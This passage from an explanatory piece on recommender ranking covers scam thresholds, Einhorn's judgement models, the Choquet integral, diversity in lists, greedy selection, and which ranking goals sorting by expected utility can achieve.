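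A *threshold* is simpler. The system removes any post whose predicted chance of being a scam is above a fixed level, whatever else the model predicts. When Facebook instead cut harmful posts' scores in half, some had such high scores that they still ranked high. X uses filters like this threshold before and after scoring.

Expected utility can be used to set the threshold. If a genuine post is worth g to the user and being scammed does L of harm, showing a post does more harm than good when the chance of a scam is above roughly g/L. For an L of 20 and posts worth between 0.2 and 0.5, the threshold should be between 1% and 2.5%. A single threshold of 2% is a reasonable approximation when posts are worth similar amounts, but it treats a post at 1.9% very differently from one at 2.1%. Keeping a scam penalty for the posts that remain reduces this difference.

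The strictest form of veto is *lexicographic order*, which works like alphabetical order. The system sorts by scam risk first and uses likes only to break ties. Predicted probabilities hardly ever tie, so the rule would rank a dull post with a 0.12% risk above an excellent post with a 0.13% risk, which almost nobody wants. Grouping the risks into low, medium and high makes the rule usable, and a weighted sum can then reproduce it. If the rest of the score is always between 0 and 1, subtracting 2 for medium risk and 4 for high risk keeps the groups in order.

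### How people combine good and bad qualities

Psychologists have studied whether people judge things by their best or worst quality, and Hillel Einhorn proposed two formulas for such judgements in 1970. The *conjunctive* model is for judgements that depend mainly on low scores. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) explains it with the example of choosing pilots. High intelligence can't make up for poor eyesight, so an airline might reject anyone below a minimum on either. The *disjunctive* model is for judgements that depend mainly on the highest score.

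Einhorn's formulas approximate these rules with logarithms:

- conjunctive: log(rating) = b1·log(x1) + b2·log(x2) + ...
- disjunctive: log(rating) = −b1·log(a1 − x1) − b2·log(a2 − x2) − ...

Each a is a constant above the highest possible score. Both formulas are sums of transformed predictions. If the scores are independent probabilities and every b is 1, the conjunctive formula ranks items by the chance that all the outcomes happen. If every a is also 1, the disjunctive formula ranks items by the chance that at least one outcome happens.

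Neither formula is a true veto. Birnbaum points out that the conjunctive formula still lets high scores compensate for low ones. With equal exponents, it ranks (0.2, 0.9) above (0.4, 0.4), with scores of 0.18 and 0.16, although the first item has the lower minimum.

The evidence that people judge this way is mixed. The conjunctive formula had a higher correlation than a weighted sum with the job rankings of 32 out of 37 people in one of Einhorn's studies, according to Birnbaum. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, the weighted sum did better for all 29 clinicians, who were judging whether psychiatric patients had neurosis or psychosis. (Birnbaum's warning that correlation can favour the wrong formula applies to both studies.)

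Einhorn thought people would use minimum levels when it was costly to accept something bad. Ogilvie tested this in two experiments by asking people to rate 40 job applicants, using six scores for each applicant. The weighted sum generally fitted their ratings better than the conjunctive formula. In the first experiment, the two formulas did equally well when the instructions described mistakes as costly, but the second experiment didn't repeat this result. Taking money away for errors made no difference.

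A later approach adds one term to a weighted sum, the *scatter* of an item's scores, which measures how far they are from their own average. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, uses the sign of this term to tell the two kinds of judgement apart. A positive weight means the high scores count for more, and a negative weight means the low ones do. With two qualities, the method can be exact:

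maximum = average + half the gap between the scores

minimum = average − half the gap

*On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies* (Ganzach and Czaczkes, 1995) found that the scatter formula fitted people's judgements better than Einhorn's two models in a comparison over 12 datasets.

However, a good fit to judgements doesn't show that the best quality is what matters. Ganzach applied the scatter formula to the 29 clinicians' judgements and found that the clinicians gave extra weight to the most worrying test scores. Experts did this more than trainees but were no more accurate. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.285 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.281 for trainees. A platform that found a similar pattern in survey answers would need to check whether the pattern reflected what users valued or only how they answered.

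Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, then tried to predict the diagnoses themselves. One strong symptom was enough for a diagnosis, which gave a clear reason for the highest score to matter. He calculated scatter separately for the neurotic and psychotic scales and added both terms to the best known weighted sum. The correlation with diagnoses in new cases rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in one test and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. Although the outcome depended partly on a maximum, the weighted sum alone predicted nearly as well across all patients, but such correlations can hide larger errors at the top of a ranking.

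### The Choquet integral

The *Choquet integral* is a family of formulas that includes the weighted sum, the maximum and the minimum. *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2010) introduces it with the example of a person who prefers an option that scores (0.4, 0.4) to options that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and considers the last two equally good. As in the earlier example of clicks and shares, no weighted sum can put the balanced option first.

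The solution is to give a weight to every combination of qualities. To calculate the score, take the lowest quality and multiply it by the weight of the full combination. Then take the gap up to the next quality and multiply it by the weight of the combination without the lowest one, and continue in this way until only the highest quality is left. For a video that scores 0.2 for funny and 0.8 for informative, the result is

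0.2 × weight of both + 0.6 × weight of informative alone

Different weights turn this one formula into each of the others:

| Funny alone | Informative alone | Both | Formula | Score of (0.2, 0.8) | Score of (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Average | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Maximum | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | Prefers balance | 0.38 | 0.40 |

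With the weights in the last row, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 0.3, so the formula represents the preferences in Grabisch and Labreuche's example.

The drawback is that ten qualities need 1,022 weights, even after fixing the weight of the full combination at 1, compared with nine for an ordinary weighted average. A designer can reduce the number by assuming that only pairs of qualities interact, or by treating all qualities alike. Marichal explains in *Aggregation of interacting criteria by means of the discrete Choquet integral* that, in the second case, the formula sorts an item's scores and gives a weight to each position, such as the highest or second-highest. Ten qualities then need only nine free weights, but the formula can't treat funny and informative differently.

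The Choquet integral also makes an assumption about overlap when its inputs are probabilities. In the earlier example, a like was worth 1 and a share 2, with or without a like. If x is the chance of a like and y the chance of a share, the Choquet score is

x + 2y − min(x, y)

The true expected utility subtracts the chance of both outcomes, and min(x, y) is the highest that chance can be. The joke's score of 0.30 is exact because the user would share it only if they also liked it. The flood warning also scores 0.30, but its true expected utility is 0.38.

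### When the user takes one item from a list

The same issue arises with whole lists, because people often use only the best item they find. Someone looking for a film, for example, will usually watch only one that evening.

Suppose that 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the animal and 40% want the car. Two pages cover each meaning, and either one fully answers anyone who wants that meaning. If the system scores each page by its chance of being useful, the animal pages get 0.6 and the car pages get 0.4. Sorting by score puts both animal pages first, so the first two results help 60% of people, whereas one page of each kind would help everyone.

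Raising the weight on car pages doesn't fix the list. Once they score higher than the animal pages, they take both of the top places and the results help only 40% of people. The second animal page is worth 0.6 on its own but nothing after the first, so no fixed score can represent its value. (YouTube's list model can use sorting because it assumes that a video's chance of a click doesn't depend on the videos above it.)

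*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of choice for longer lists. In one example, a user wants a romance with probability 70% and an action film with probability 30%. The platform doesn't know which films of each kind the user will like most. To maximise the total value of ten recommended films, it should recommend ten romances, because each has a higher expected value than an action film. But if the user will watch only the best one, the tenth romance adds very little.

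Suppose the value of each film of the right kind follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The best of *a* films then has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*a*. Ten romances are worth 0.7 × 2.93 = 2.05, while seven romances and three action films are worth 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83 = 2.37, the highest value of any mixture. The best list matches the user's 70–30 split, although the formula includes no bonus for variety.

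The best mixture depends on how much the films vary. Applying the results of Peng and colleagues to the same user gives these shares for a long list:

| What the user gets from the list | Share of romances |
|---|---|
| Total value of all the films | 100% |
| Best film, values spread evenly between 0 and a maximum | 60% |
| Best film, exponential values | 70% |
| Best film, a few exceptional films (Pareto distribution with exponent 2) | 84% |

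Searching further among the romances is worthwhile when a few films are exceptional, but less so when values have a ceiling, because a handful of romances will probably include one close to that ceiling.

The best list can even give most of its places to the kind of item that people want less often. Peng and colleagues compare this with supermarkets, which give ice cream much more space than milk although customers are less likely to buy ice cream. Customers who want milk will accept almost any milk, but those who want ice cream prefer different flavours. Suppose each item of one kind has a 90% chance of suiting someone who wants that kind, and each item of another kind has a 20% chance. In a very long list, the second kind should get about ten times as many places as the first.

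These results assume that the user looks through the list and recognises the best item. They apply less well to a feed in which someone reads and enjoys twenty posts, where the total value of the posts may be a better measure than the value of the best one. Even then, two posts with the same joke are worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

### Choosing items one at a time

The value of a list has *diminishing returns* if an item never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter list contained in it. *Greedy selection* takes advantage of this by picking the most valuable item first, then repeatedly picking the remaining item that adds the most to the list so far. For the "jaguar" search, it first picks an animal page worth 0.6. The other animal page would now add nothing and a car page would add 0.4, so it picks a car page next.

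In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that a greedy list has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible list of the same length. The result requires that returns diminish, that adding an item never lowers the list's value, and that an empty list has a value of zero.

Let k be the number of places, B the value of the best list and V the value of the list so far. Adding every item from the best list would bring the value to at least B. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from those k items add up to at least B − V, so at least one of them would add (B − V)/k or more. The greedy pick adds at least that much. Each pick therefore reduces the gap to B by at least a fraction 1/k, and after k picks the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × B, which is less than B/e.

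The result is usually better than this minimum, but greedy selection does make mistakes. Suppose there is also a general page that satisfies 65 of every 100 people, 35 who want the animal and 30 who want the car. Greedy selection takes the general page first and then an animal page, which together satisfy 90 people. An animal page and a car page would satisfy all 100.

The guarantee doesn't apply when items are worth more together than separately. The second half of a two-part documentary may be useless without the first, so greedy selection could leave out both. A platform can treat such a pair as one item if it knows they are connected.

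Greedy selection takes much less computation than trying every list. There are more than two trillion ways to choose the 35 posts that X shows from the 50 it keeps after scoring, but greedy selection would need only 1,155 calculations of what a post would add. Estimating what a post would add is the hard part, because the platform has to predict how one post changes the value of another. X's discount for repeated authors is a crude estimate of this kind, because it is the same whether an author's second post repeats the first or is about something else.

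### Which rankings sorting can produce

*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) identifies exactly which ranking goals a system can achieve by sorting items by expected utility. Another version of the "jaguar" search shows why this method cannot achieve some goals.

Suppose there are two identical animal pages and one car page, and that each page satisfies half of the people who want its meaning. Users read down the list until a page satisfies them. The list is worth 1 if that happens at the first result, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third. This measure is the *expected reciprocal rank*. With 60% of people wanting the animal, the possible orders have these values:

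| Order | Value |
|---|---|
| Animal, car, animal | 0.450 |
| Animal, animal, car | 0.442 |
| Car, animal, animal | 0.400 |

The best order puts the car page between the two animal pages. Ranking pages by expected utility can't produce this order, because the animal pages are identical and so have the same score.

There are two best orders, because either animal page can come first. Getting from one to the other by swapping neighbouring results requires passing through a worse order, in which the animal pages are next to each other. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that, in general, sorting by some expected utility works for every set of beliefs about what users want if and only if any best ranking can always be turned into any other by swapping neighbouring results without passing through a worse ranking.

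Several common measures of search quality pass the test, though not all with the same utility. *Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) adds up the relevance of the results, with less weight on lower positions. The system should therefore sort by expected relevance, which puts both animal pages first. The normalised version divides each list's total by the highest total possible for what the user wanted, so the utility is relevance divided by that highest total.

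The best possible total is 1 for people who want the car, because only one page is relevant, and 1.63 for people who want the animal. Dividing by these totals gives the car page an expected utility of 0.4/1 = 0.40 and each animal page 0.6/1.63 = 0.37, so the car page should come first. The three measures therefore give three different best orders for the same pages and users, and two of those orders come from sorting.

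Expected reciprocal rank fails the test because it rewards variety. *Average precision* takes the share of results that are relevant from the top of the list down to each relevant one, then averages those shares. It also fails, but because this calculation favours keeping pages with the same meaning together.

In Calauzènes and Usunier's framework, an item's score can depend on the other candidates. A system that sees all three pages could produce any order by giving them scores of 3, 2 and 1. But the slightly better animal page should come first, followed by the car page and then the other animal page. If a tiny change in the evidence reverses which animal page is better, the two should swap places. Their scores therefore have to jump suddenly, which makes them hard for a model to learn. A more sophisticated training method may not help, because Calauzènes and Usunier also prove that no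 convex training loss (one without misleading local optima) can be guaranteed to find the best ranking for such a goal.

Improving a list by swapping neighbouring items can get stuck for the same reason. When a goal passes the test, any list that no such swap can improve is a best list. For expected reciprocal rank with eight items, nearly 70% of randomly generated cases had several lists that no such swap could improve, and one case had 23. In a separate experiment with four items, a quarter of the lists that were stuck below the best fell short of it by more than 10% of the range between best and worst.

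Greedy selection finds the best order for the three "jaguar" pages. It puts an animal page first, gaining 0.30. The car page goes second because it adds 0.10, while the other animal page would add only 0.075, since the first page has already satisfied half of the people who want the animal. Recalculating the scores after each pick lets the system separate two identical pages, which a single sort can't do.

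A similar approach helps when a platform wants to treat groups of items fairly. In *Scoring is Not Enough*, a working draft, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2025) combine the usefulness of a list with a penalty for favouring one group of items over another. Whether moving an item up reduces the penalty depends on which other items are near the top. They give examples in which no fixed scores achieve the best trade-offs between usefulness and fairness, even if the system knows every item's true relevance and group. Adding randomness to the scores doesn't solve the problem. In their experiments, predicting only relevance and then building each list almost greedily often did nearly as well as trying every order.
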